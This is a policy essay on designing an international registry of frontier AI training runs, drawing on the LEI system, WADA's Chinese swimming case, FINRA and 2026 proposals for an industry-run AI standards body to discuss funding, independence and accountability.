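At the end of June 2026, 3,106,013 LEIs were active, and the system had issued about 92,000 of them in the previous three months. The active total includes almost 1.2 million lapsed codes, whose holders had missed a renewal. The other 1,926,977, or 62 per cent, were in good standing. The renewal rate was 57.1 per cent. *Higher data quality due to increasing renewal rate in the third quarter*, a vendor's summary of GLEIF's figures, gives a higher rate of 61.9 per cent for the third quarter of 2022.

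Renewal rates differ widely between countries. GLEIF's report gives a renewal rate of 89.8 per cent for Japan and a non-renewal rate of 97.8 per cent for China. LEI Worldwide, which sells LEI services, calculated from GLEIF's April statistics that 60 per cent of the codes of American operating companies had lapsed, along with 55 per cent of British ones and 15 per cent of Indian ones. The company suggests that providers in the United States and Britain compete to issue codes and neglect renewals. But GLEIF ranks the United States as the second least competitive market, after China, which fits that explanation poorly.

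LEI Worldwide's other explanation is more convincing. India's central bank ties the code to continuing banking obligations, so a company soon notices if its code lapses. In Britain, firms must renew the code if they have to report their transactions to the regulator. The manufacturer only buys bonds through its bank, so it needed a code to enter the market but has little reason to keep paying for it. Registrants apparently keep their records current when they still need the code.

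Other measures of quality look much better. GLEIF's *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2026) gives the system an average data quality score of 99.99, presumably out of 100, for August 2026. The score is better read as evidence that the records pass GLEIF's own tests. It can't measure how recently anyone checked them, given the number of lapsed codes. Issuers had fully confirmed the name, address and other basic details in authoritative public sources for 87.9 per cent of records. For the rest, some or all of the details depended on the company's word.

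Ownership is harder to confirm. In 42.6 per cent of cases where a company named a direct parent that also had an LEI, the only evidence of the relationship was what the company had told the issuer. This matters for an AI registry because a developer could train a model through a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name.

Users can challenge any record they think is wrong. About 80 per cent of challenges in August led to a correction or other update, and challenges took five days on average to close. The updates show that outsiders find mistakes the issuers have missed. The 80 per cent figure is not an estimate of how many errors the database contains, because people challenge records that already look wrong.

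### Overseers who leave the standards alone

The Regulatory Oversight Committee has authority over the LEI system's standards. In international accounting, by contrast, a private body of experts, the International Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules, which more than 140 jurisdictions require for all or most listed companies. The board belongs to the IFRS Foundation, a nonprofit whose trustees appoint the experts, raise money and check that the board consults the public properly. Since 2009 the trustees have answered to a Monitoring Board of public authorities, including the European Commission, the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Japan's Financial Services Agency.

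The Monitoring Board approves trustees' appointments and reviews their work. It can refer a problem to the standard-setters, who must explain why if they don't take it up. It can't write or veto standards, so a finance ministry that wants a more lenient rule for its country's banks has no direct way to order one through the foundation.

Governments can still apply pressure from outside, because a standard has legal force only where they adopt it. In October 2008, a few months before the Monitoring Board was created, European governments wanted to let banks reclassify assets whose market prices had collapsed, and threatened to change the rule for the EU themselves. The standard-setters changed it within days, without their usual public consultation. Formally separating overseers from experts gives limited protection against a government whose adoption the system needs.

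A training-run registry needs elements of each arrangement. Public authorities would set the threshold and the counting rules, as the LEI committee sets standards. Governments should stay out of how the registry handles a particular company's entry, just as the Monitoring Board approves appointments and reviews procedures but does not set accounting standards.

### The same layers for training runs

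| Layer | LEI system | Training-run registry | Task in the registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | Financial Stability Board | The founding governments | Write the statutes |
| Overseer | Regulatory Oversight Committee | A committee of national AI authorities | Set the threshold and counting rules, approve the budget and directors |
| Operator | GLEIF | A nonprofit foundation | Keep the central record, match entries, audit registrars |
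| Registrar | Accredited issuers | One accredited registrar in each country | Receive filings, check the figures, question companies |
| Registrant | Companies, funds and other organisations | Developers, with confirmation from compute providers | File and correct entries |
| Source of legal force | National and EU law | National and EU law | Require registration and punish false filings |

Suppose a French developer plans a run in a Norwegian data centre. It files with the French registrar, which checks the arithmetic and sends the agreed fields to the foundation. The cloud provider confirms its part of the run to the Norwegian registrar. The foundation compares the two reports and finds that the developer declared 60,000 chips and the provider 75,000. It asks both registrars to resolve the difference, and French officials question the developer. If the other 15,000 chips were generating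 synthetic training data and the rules don't cover that, the committee decides whether they count.

LEI applicants can choose their issuer and later move to another. Developers shouldn't have that choice, for the same reason that shipowners shouldn't be able to leave a strict classification society for a lenient one. But if each country has only one registrar, withdrawing accreditation becomes harder. When GLEIF withdraws an issuer's accreditation, another issuer can take over its records, as happened in Croatia. If the AI register's foundation withdrew accreditation from the American or Chinese registrar, no other registrar could take over, and the register would lose most of its entries. The foundation's realistic sanction would be to publish that a country's entries had failed an audit.

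A new registry could also use existing LEIs. The sample entry for a training run has a field for the developer's company number, which could hold its LEI. If regulators in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany asked for the same code on their forms, their files on a company would share an identifier. The code wouldn't link those files to a particular training run, so each run would still need its own number.

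### Forty confidential entries instead of three million public ones

The LEI system can tolerate many errors because one outdated address among 3.1 million records does almost no harm. In a register of 40 training runs, a lapse rate of 38 per cent would leave about 15 entries out of date, and one of them might still list a run as planned months after it finished. The foundation would have to follow up on every overdue closing entry individually, which is feasible with 40 runs.

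Financing would have to change as well. Forty registrants paying $75 each would raise $3,000, less than a week of one engineer's time would cost. A small register therefore needs large fees or public money, though it would at least have less reason than GLEIF to look for more customers. GLEIF's income grows with the number of codes, and the foundation now promotes them well beyond finance, as Biometric Update describes. A registry with the same fee structure would earn more from a lower threshold, which is another reason not to let the operator set it.

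The public also helps check LEI data, since anyone can compare a company's record with the official companies register and challenge a mistake. If a training-run registry showed outsiders only that a run exceeded 10^26 FLOP, they would have no exact figure to challenge, and no public source lists the true amount. The foundation would have to rely on auditors and compute providers' records instead.

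Overseers who can see a registry's confidential entries could misuse them. Members of the LEI committee may use non-public information only for oversight, but the charter makes an exception for their responsibilities under national law. This exception matters little in the LEI system, where most of the confidential information concerns a foundation's internal affairs. In a training-run registry, the same exception could let a government pass a foreign rival's plans to its own intelligence service. The overseers could do most of their work with totals, audit findings and anonymised cases, so members wouldn't need routine access to each other's entries.

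Companies want an LEI because it lets them trade, and registering reveals little about them, since their names and addresses are usually public already. A developer, however, may not want anyone to know it has started a training run. Even companies that benefited from an LEI often stopped updating it once they had what they wanted, so developers with less to gain would probably need a stronger reason to keep their entries accurate.

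The financial authorities also agreed on the purpose of the LEI before building the system. The G20's leaders had endorsed the principles, and each authority that joined the oversight committee promised to support the LEI's introduction. A shared list of company names threatened no country's position in finance. Governments now discussing AI want different things from a register: some would use it to count large training runs, others to enforce a ban on runs above a certain size. If the founders left that choice to the oversight committee, its members would reopen the question whenever they decided which fields to put on the form, and if they worked by consensus, they could block one another indefinitely.

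## Accountability: who can demand answers and impose consequences

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A committee of governments can approve a registry's rules and budget every year without giving a developer anywhere to take a complaint when the operator mishandles its filing. The developer needs a forum that can make the operator explain what happened, decide whether it was at fault and impose a consequence.

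The forum that demands answers can be a court, an auditor, a parliament or a journalist, and it doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. Ombudsmen usually can't punish the agencies they investigate, but a parliament that reads their reports can put pressure on a minister. Bovens also counts informal consequences, such as a damaged reputation. He requires only that some consequence be possible, because otherwise the actor is just supplying information.

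Suppose a registry's operator takes four months to correct an entry that wrongly shows a company's closing report as overdue. Accountability means that the operator has to justify this past delay to a body that can rule on it and, perhaps, order a refund of the company's fee. Publishing a log of corrections provides transparency, because outsiders can see the delay, but nobody in particular has to examine it. The operator is being responsive if it asks developers what they want and hires more staff. The oversight committee might also use its power to direct the operator in advance by setting a ten-day limit for future corrections.

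In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a mechanism, which lets others demand answers and impose consequences, from accountability as a virtue, which people have in mind when they praise an organisation for being open and fair. A registry's operator could have the virtue under one director and lose it under the next, so the registry's founders can't rely on it.

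### Who is entitled to ask

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) distinguishes two views of who may hold the powerful accountable. The delegation model gives this right to those who entrusted them with power, while the participation model gives it to those affected by their actions. A registry's founding governments would have a claim under the delegation model. Developers would have one under the participation model, and so, arguably, would everyone affected by the AI models they train.

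This difference explains why people disagree about whether the World Bank is accountable. Its officials feel closely supervised because they answer to the member states, while its critics call it unaccountable because the poor people its projects affect have no say over it. Grant and Keohane conclude that such organisations are highly accountable, but mainly to powerful states.

Grant and Keohane (2005) list seven accountability mechanisms that already operate in world politics. Hierarchical, supervisory, fiscal and legal accountability rely mainly on delegation, while market, peer and public reputational accountability rely on forms of participation.

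| Mechanism | Who demands answers | How it might work in a registry |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors within the organisation | The director dismisses an employee who copied a confidential file |
| Supervisory | States or organisations that act as principals | The oversight committee removes the director |
| Fiscal | Funders | Governments cut the operator's budget |
| Legal | Courts | A judge awards a developer damages |
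| Market | Investors and consumers | Barely at all, since developers couldn't file elsewhere |
| Peer | Similar organisations | National registrars stop sharing data with one that leaks |
| Public reputational | The public and peers | Bad press makes other governments reluctant to join |

Adding forums doesn't necessarily improve control. Bovens describes a "problem of many eyes", in which an organisation answers to several forums that apply different standards. Developers would judge a registry by how well it kept their secrets, while researchers would judge it by how much it published, so an operator that satisfied one group could disappoint the other.

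### The World Anti-Doping Agency

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) is a private foundation under Swiss law, headquartered in Montreal. It writes the World Anti-Doping Code and checks that national agencies and sports federations follow it. Governments and the Olympic movement each provide half of its funding and have an equal say in governing it, although later reforms added some independent members. According to LawInSport's *WADA Foundation Board approves changes to Statutes and Governance Regulations*, the Swiss authorities must also approve changes to the foundation's statutes.

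The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) is a private foundation and can't bind governments, so states adopted a convention against doping through UNESCO in 2005. Its parties commit to the principles of the World Anti-Doping Code and support equal funding of WADA by governments and the Olympic movement. The convention gives WADA backing in international law but doesn't make it an intergovernmental organisation, and it includes no procedure for a state to discipline WADA.

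WADA therefore has supervisors, funders and a legal home. In 2021 it faced a decision that tested all of them.

#### Twenty-three positive tests

At a national swimming competition in Shijiazhuang, China, around the start of 2021, 23 swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a banned heart drug. In *Investigation Report*, Cottier (2024) counted 28 positive results in 60 tests. The Chinese anti-doping agency, CHINADA, concluded that the swimmers had unknowingly ingested the drug, probably at their hotel's restaurant. The swimmers came from different provinces and clubs, and the doses were too small to improve their performance. CHINADA decided that no swimmer had broken the rules.

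WADA and the international swimming federation could both have appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, but each consulted experts and decided not to. WADA had doubts about the contamination theory but found good evidence for it and no more likely explanation. Several of the swimmers competed at the Tokyo Olympics that summer, and some won medals. Their rivals didn't know about the case and had no right of appeal under the Code.

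The Beijing laboratory entered the results in WADA's database, whose entries nobody can delete or alter, in March 2021. The database notifies WADA, the national agency and the international federation of positive results by email. According to the timeline in The Sports Examiner's *WADA investigator's report shows CHINADA did not follow the rules*, CHINADA also wrote to WADA about its investigation in April and sent a draft decision for comment in May. WADA replied to neither. The right offices had a reliable record, but no outside forum knew enough to ask about it.

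That changed in April 2024, when The New York Times and the German broadcaster ARD reported the tests (Dawn, *Final report clears WADA over China swimmers*). On 23 April WADA's director general contacted Eric Cottier, a former Swiss prosecutor, to investigate. WADA asked him whether there was any sign of bias towards China or undue interference in its assessment, and whether its decision not to appeal had been reasonable.

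Cottier found no bias and considered the decision reasonable. CHINADA stressed these findings in a September 2024 statement. But Cottier also criticised how the two agencies had worked.

 

He had trouble reconstructing WADA's own work because the file consisted of unnumbered and often repeated emails, and no formal document recorded the decision not to appeal or the reasons for it. According to AccessWDUN, he called WADA's silence "curious, in the face of a procedure that does not respect the fundamental rules", and attributed the lapses more to expediency than to favouritism.

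Travis Tygart, the head of the US Anti-Doping Agency, objected that WADA had restricted the inquiry to "two surface questions" (*Statement from USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart on WADA's Full Cottier Report*). His objection was fair, because an organisation that chooses the questions can leave out awkward ones. However, WADA guaranteed Cottier's independence and let him hire experts, and he had forensic specialists check whether WADA had given him the complete file. His comments also went well beyond answering the two questions.

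By Bovens's definition, the review was a modest form of accountability, because Cottier could question and judge WADA but any consequences depended on WADA's Executive Committee. The committee set up a working group and, in December 2024, unanimously approved changes based on the findings, according to WADA's *Working Group Cottier Report Implementation* (2024).

#### The United States stops paying

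The US government wanted stronger consequences. It did not pay its 2024 contribution by the 31 December deadline, and the penalty in WADA's statutes took effect the next day. The Sports Examiner's *U.S. did not pay its '24 World Anti-Doping Agency dues* reports that, under Article 6.6, representatives of a country that hasn't paid automatically lose their seats on the board and the Executive Committee. The United States had gained its Executive Committee seat only in 2023, through the presidency of a council of sports ministers from the Americas, according to testimony published by the Senate Commerce Committee.

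The United States didn't pay WADA in 2025 or 2026 either. Mile A Minute's *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026) puts the total owed at $11,425,221, of which almost $4 million was due for 2026. The Olympic movement matches what governments pay, so WADA can lose two dollars for every dollar a government withholds. If the movement matched none of the unpaid American contribution, the 2026 shortfall would be $7.9 million, about 15 per cent of that year's budget. WADA has reduced research funding and left posts vacant. Russia hasn't paid either, though it blames sanctions and says it has tried.

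The working group recommended taking some testing duties at major events away from the host country's anti-doping agency. This would affect the United States, which had complained the loudest, because Tygart's agency will be the host agency at the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles. In June 2026 the director of the White House drug policy office protested that WADA had excluded American officials from a meeting on the proposals, and WADA's spokesman answered that the United States hadn't paid its dues (Associated Press, *US drug czar blasts WADA*, 2026). The Executive Committee approved the change unanimously in September. From January 2027, the host's agency will have no part in planning tests or choosing which athletes to test, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (*WADA tightens Olympic anti-doping rules despite US opposition*, 2026).

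The reform is defensible, because a host's agency has an obvious conflict of interest over its own athletes. But the United States had no vote on it. It had withheld money to force WADA to answer, and in doing so had given up the seats from which its officials could have questioned WADA directly.

#### Equal control and unequal pressure

Equal control did keep WADA independent of any one government. Despite losing a major contributor, the agency approved a 2027 budget 8.5 per cent higher than the year before, and it didn't reopen the swimmers' case to get the money back. An AI registry would need the same independence, because an operator that one country could bankrupt could not be neutral.

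Dividing the seats between two groups did less to make anyone check WADA's work in 2021. The swimming federation, from the sporting half of the system, reached the same conclusion as WADA and also kept it quiet. The division determines who governs an organisation, but it doesn't create a forum for people outside both groups, such as the swimmers who finished behind medallists without knowing about the medallists' tests.

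It is less clear whether withholding dues counts as accountability. Grant and Keohane use the withholding of UN dues as their example of fiscal accountability. When the United States withheld its WADA dues, it was a recognised funder, acted after the event and gave reasons. But Grant and Keohane also require both sides to accept the standards and the right of one to judge the other, so they exclude unilateral coercion. WADA's statutes treat non-payment as a default that carries a penalty, not as a judgement on the agency. In his statement on the withheld payment, Tygart called the dues voluntary. Refusing to pay voluntary dues is lawful, but WADA does not have to accept the refusal as a judgement.

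The American action therefore looks more like pressure than accountability. It would have been closer to accountability if an independent panel had first found WADA at fault and the statutes had then allowed funders to withhold a set share of their contributions until the agency corrected the fault.

A registry's founders could borrow that arrangement. They could also take away the vote of a government in arrears but still let it attend, ask questions and lodge complaints. They should avoid matched funding, which doubles the loss if one angry government withholds its contribution.

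### A leaked entry

In the sample registry entry, only governments can see that the developer's run will use 2 × 10^26 FLOP and end on 9 May 2027. Suppose a rival obtains those details in March, releases its own model two weeks before the run ends, and wins a $40 million contract the developer had expected to get.

A developer whose registry entry has leaked first has to find out who leaked it. If the developer is French, the leak could have come from the French registrar, the foundation that keeps the central record, or any of several ministries with access to that record. Bovens calls this the "problem of many hands", where so many people have handled a matter that outsiders can't tell who is responsible. One of his solutions is to hold the organisation liable as a whole. The foundation could compensate the developer for any leak from the system, then use its access logs to identify the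 registrar or ministry at fault and recover the money from it.

What the developer can do next depends on the operator's legal form.

| Step | If the operator is a private foundation | If it is a treaty body with immunity |
|---|---|---|
| Complain to the operator | Internal inquiry and perhaps an apology | The same |
| Complain to the overseers | They can replace the director, but not award damages unless the rules allow it | The same |
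| Go to the host state's supervisor of foundations | It can make the foundation follow its statutes | No such supervisor |
| Sue the operator | Damages, if the developer proves fault and loss | Only if the body waives its immunity or the treaty allows the claim |
| Sue the rival | Possible under trade-secret law, with the operator's logs as evidence | Possible, but a court can't compel the body to produce its files |
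| Ask its home government for help | Diplomatic pressure or withheld dues | The same, plus any procedure in the treaty for disputes between states |

#### Suing a foundation

If the foundation is Swiss, as WADA and GLEIF are, the developer can sue it in a Swiss court. Winning would be difficult because the developer would have to show that the leak came from the foundation, that the foundation was careless and that the leak was why the developer lost the contract. The rival might say it had already planned the earlier release, or had heard the date from someone at the cloud provider.

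Even a plaintiff that won its whole case might not collect $40 million. A foundation with a yearly budget of $8 million couldn't pay that sum without insurance, and its terms of service would probably cap its liability. A court could order the rival to stop using a stolen design, but it couldn't undo the disclosure of a date.

#### Suing a treaty body

International organisations usually have immunity from national courts, so that no member state can control them through its judges. A registry trusted by both China and the United States would have good reason to seek this immunity, because without it an American judge could order the operator to hand over Chinese filings.

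Legal immunity can leave people harmed by an international organisation without a remedy. In 2010 cholera broke out in Haiti after sewage from a UN peacekeepers' camp polluted a river, and it killed about 10,000 people. The UN's convention on immunities requires the organisation to provide a way of settling private claims against it. But the UN declared the victims' claims "not receivable", saying they would involve a review of political and policy matters, and an American appeals court upheld its immunity in 2016.

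Courts have narrowed such immunity in places. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights held that German courts could respect the European Space Agency's immunity in an employment dispute, but it gave significant weight to the fact that the workers had a reasonable alternative to suing. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the main American statute gives international organisations no more protection than foreign governments have, and people can sue foreign governments over commercial activities. That ruling would do little to help the developer, since keeping an official register probably isn't commercial, and a treaty can grant wider immunity than the statute.

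#### A remedy that works for both forms

Under either legal form, the founding agreement could create an independent claims panel. Neither the operator nor the developer's home government would choose the panel's members, who could read the access logs in confidence. To avoid the weakness of ICANN's independent reviews, the panel would need the power to award compensation, correct an entry and order changes in how the operator handles files.

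The agreement could, for instance, cap awards at $10 million and lower the developer's burden of proof. Once the developer showed that information from its confidential fields had reached a rival, the operator would have to show that the information had come from another source. A one-off deposit of $250,000 from each of 40 registrants would create a reserve large enough for one award at the cap. Developers might fairly object to insuring themselves against the operator's mistakes, in which case governments would have to fund the reserve.

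### Countries with nothing to register

Most countries have no frontier developer, so they would have no filings that could leak. They are concerned instead that the registry's operator might ignore an overdue closing entry for months, while criminals obtained the unreported model and used it to attack a hospital's computers in a country that had never hosted a training run.

The hospital would have little chance of suing the operator successfully. A court would probably find that a record-keeper owed no duty to a hospital abroad, and that a prompt reminder to the developer would not have prevented the attack. The country's government would have a better claim to an explanation. If it helped to found the registry, it could ask as one of the operator's principals. Otherwise, it would have to base its claim on having been affected, and the agreement might give it no forum for that claim.

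These countries pay too little to gain influence by withholding their contributions. Benin's assessed contribution to WADA for 2026 was $1,365, according to A Mile A Minute, while the United States owed about 2,900 times as much. Advocacy groups could speak for people in such countries, but Grant and Keohane point out that most of these groups answer to few people besides their own donors and members.

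The founding agreement could instead give every member state, whatever it pays, the right to put a written question to the operator and receive an answer within 30 days. Any five members could together require an independent inquiry. States might misuse these rights to learn a foreign company's plans, so the investigator, not the governments asking, would read the confidential entry and report whether the operator had followed its rules. Countries outside the registry could submit questions to the same investigator, who would decide which questions deserved an inquiry.

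## Independence from the companies that pay

An investigator who reads a developer's confidential entry should be free to criticise the developer, even if the developer's fees help pay for the investigation. A registry's operator is independent if companies can't use their position to change its decisions. Companies can gain this influence through money, appointments, information or staff.

A company can influence the registry's operator if the operator would have to lay off staff when the company stopped paying. Companies also have influence if they choose the directors, who decide whether the chief executive keeps the job. An operator with secure funding and outside directors can still depend on companies for information, because it may see only the records they choose to show it. Its staff may also have divided loyalties, since an engineer who hopes to work for a developer, or still owns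 its shares, has a reason not to press it about a missing figure.

Independence from companies is different from neutrality between states, which means treating rival countries and their developers alike. If the US Treasury paid for a registry and American civil servants ran it, OpenAI might have no influence over it, but China would hardly consider it neutral. A registry financed equally by American and Chinese companies might treat both countries fairly but fail to scrutinize the companies that fund it.

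### How FINRA works

Most of the 2026 proposals for AI use the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Self-regulatory organisations are industry-funded bodies that make and enforce rules for their members, usually under a public supervisor.

More than 3,000 firms belong to FINRA, because membership is compulsory for almost all brokers. They pay a charge on their gross revenue, another for each registered employee and a small fee on trades, so the largest firms pay far more than small ones. FINRA must file any fee change with the SEC. The change can take effect on filing, but the SEC then has 60 days to suspend it.

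FINRA's by-laws require public governors to outnumber industry governors on its board. Member firms elect some of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, medium-sized and large firms. The SEC appoints no governors and exercises control mainly through FINRA's rules. FINRA drafts a rule, the SEC publishes it for comment, and in most cases the rule takes effect only if the SEC finds it consistent with securities law. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

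If FINRA's examiners suspect a brokerage of overcharging its clients, the firm must hand over its records and let its employees testify, because refusing is itself an offence that can end its membership. FINRA's enforcement staff bring a complaint before a panel, usually made up of a FINRA hearing officer and two people with industry experience. The panel can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC and finally to a federal appeals court, although the Alpine Securities ruling has cast doubt on expulsions that take effect before the SEC has reviewed them.

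These rules protect FINRA's access to information well. They also make it hard for its members to cut off its funding, since a firm that stops paying can't stay in business. They do less to keep its staff independent of the industry, because people who understand brokerages have usually worked for one and may want to again.

A board with a public majority evidently doesn't guarantee strict enforcement. FINRA has one, and critics still say it is too lenient. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn 2026) cites Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, who considers its fines so low that some large brokerages would rather pay one occasionally than bear the cost of compliance. FINRA can also label high-risk firms "restricted" to warn investors. It labelled none in the first year, while SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 that deserved it. SLCG sells advice to securities litigation firms and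 used only public information, so its count may be too high, but it is hard to believe that no firm deserved the label.

### From a federal plan to a private one

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be a federally overseen partnership or a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Most of the money would probably come from industry, because testing large models takes expensive staff and a lot of computing.

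The body would set benchmarks and classify models that scored above certain thresholds as "Frontier-class". At first, developers would voluntarily share such models for review "up to 30 days before release". Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger became serious enough. Kahn gives the review period as at least 30 days, which would be a much stronger commitment, because Hassabis's wording would allow a laboratory to hand over its model two days before release.

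This body would not keep a register of training runs. Developers can't benchmark a model before training it, so they couldn't know before a run whether the resulting model would be covered. The body would also have no reason to examine a model that its developer never released.

The idea quickly gained support. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed on the outline: outside testing before release, and a body that sets standards, certifies compliance and can limit access to systems it considers too dangerous. Kahn summarises a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a federal version, which the White House was reviewing. The SEC would have overseen it, as it oversees FINRA. But the SEC's power over FINRA comes from securities law, so Congress would probably have had to extend it before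 the SEC could supervise AI developers.

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who now directs research at the nonprofit LawZero, told Kahn's readers that the plan should have included independent audits of whether companies had met the standards and a precise timetable for moving from voluntary to mandatory testing.

Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the federal plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the three companies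 would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) reported in July that Hassabis also hoped for a launch by the end of 2026. No credible report of a launch had appeared by 4 December. According to Stan, the authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies have not said what it could do to a member that ignored its standards, and the terms of membership, the fees and the make-up of the board are also unknown.

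The companies describe FINRA as their model, but the reported plan leaves out what makes FINRA's members obey it. Brokers join because federal law gives them little choice, and the SEC can change FINRA's rules or overturn its decisions. A developer that disliked a ruling by the new authority could leave and keep selling its models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would also be founders, members and presumably the main funders, so losing any one of them might threaten the authority's existence.

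### Auditors, standards and the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. It is 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #83* lists four commitments. Each company should monitor its models during training and deployment through internal controls, set up a team to oversee those controls, have an outside party assess them, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports.

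The White House added dates after meeting with the companies on 3 December. The companies would form the internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month. They would have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and the board committees would aim to meet by the same day, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are standards to check against.

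A company that signed the Accord chooses its auditor, pays it and can presumably replace it. The auditor can report to a board committee as well as to managers, but the committee's members also belong to the company. David Robinson, who recently left a senior post on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that the Accord was "no substitute for hard law". Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). The Accord does envisage that its steps might later become law.

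Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, doubts that a government regulator would be the answer (*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, 2026). He reads *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court decision of June 2026, as leaving every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House. A president could then dismiss the head of an AI agency for being too strict with a favoured company, or too lenient with a disfavoured one.

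Gadinis argues that AI companies already have safety frameworks, review committees and outside testers, but lack an independently written standard and a corps of auditors to check that each company has met it. He bases his design on accounting. The international accounting standard-setter, which now has a Monitoring Board of public authorities, began in 1973 as a group of the profession's own bodies. The SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 it reformed its funding, appointments and staffing together. The people who set the standards became full-time, gave up their ties to their firms and began to draw salaries from a foundation they did not control.

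The history supports independent standards, but it also shows how much they depended on a regulator. The profession ran its own standards body for about 25 years before the SEC made recognition conditional on reform. If New York or the European Commission said it would accept certificates from the Standards Authority for Frontier AI only once most of its directors came from outside the industry, the companies would have a similar reason to give up control. Gadinis's objection to political interference applies here too, since by his account the SEC now answers to the president. It would be harder for one president to direct several governments acting together.

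The right to see a company's books comes from securities law, not accounting standards, and AI has no general equivalent. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for access to models among ten gaps. Australia plans to close that gap with a statutory regulator. Proposals its government announced on 10 November would require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents rapidly, with significant penalties for noncompliance. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there is no draft legislation, start date or threshold yet. In the United States, several bipartisan bills would require independent audits or evaluations before deployment, but none had become law by late November, according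 to Tam's *United States*.

### Paying for judgements and paying for records

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy accept that the FINRA model could be reasonable, but name five problems its designers would have to solve: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement.

A testing body that AI companies pay for has been compared to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that wanted to sell mortgage-backed bonds paid an agency to rate them. If one agency seemed likely to give a low rating, the bank could go to another, so a strict agency lost income. The investors who relied on the ratings had no part in choosing the agency. The official American inquiry into the crisis found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A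 in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

Payment did harm because the bank could also choose who rated its bonds, and because the rating was an opinion that an analyst could shade without stating anything false. FINRA's members pay it but can't choose another regulator. A registrar that only records runs would have a monopoly in its country and few judgments to make. If a developer and its cloud provider report different numbers of chips, the discrepancy exists no matter who pays the registrar. Payment could still influence how the registrar responded, for example whether it questioned the developer that week or waited until the closing entry.

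The other problems also look different for a register.

| Problem | For a body that tests models | For a register of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Companies pay for judgements on their own products | Most entries need no judgement, but doubtful runs and late filings do |
| National security | Test results may reveal dangerous capabilities, and spies will want access to unreleased models | It holds no models or test results, but it does hold training plans |
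| Legitimacy | Allies may reject an American body that industry funds, and the public may want jobs and privacy examined | The public can expect less of a record, but allies will still ask who controls it |
| Access and talent | Testers need the models, which companies now share at their discretion, and few people can test them well | Registrars need chip logs and contracts, and a few engineers who can read them |
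| Measurement | No settled method exists, and models change between tests | Compute can be estimated fairly well, but the counting rules need updating |

A clear rule reduces the problem of measurement the most. It also reduces the problem of independence, because it leaves a registrar who is friendly to developers less to overlook. It does much less to solve the problem of access. Without a legal right to chip logs, a registrar would know only what developers chose to declare, even with a generous public budget.

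Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy also worry about "composition drift", in which a board's public members gradually acquire interests that pull the board away from public priorities. This could happen to a registry's board of outsiders too. A director who joined from a university in 2027 might be advising a developer by 2029. The founders could require directors to declare such work every year and to leave the board if they took it on.

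Staffing is a harder problem, because the people who understand large training runs mostly work for the companies that carry them out. A strict ban on former employees would exclude many of the best candidates. Kahn reports that the Trump administration dropped its first choice to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, because he had worked for Anthropic. The person it appointed instead left after about three months. A registry could hire former employees but require them to sell their shares, keep them away from their former employer's entries for two years, and bar them from joining a developer for a year after they leave.

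Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would protect a testing body by separating three functions and their funding from the start: writing the specifications for what counts as safe and tested, building the shared testing infrastructure, and carrying out evaluations. AI companies would not fund the specifications, but they could pay for the infrastructure through an engineering body such as MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks.

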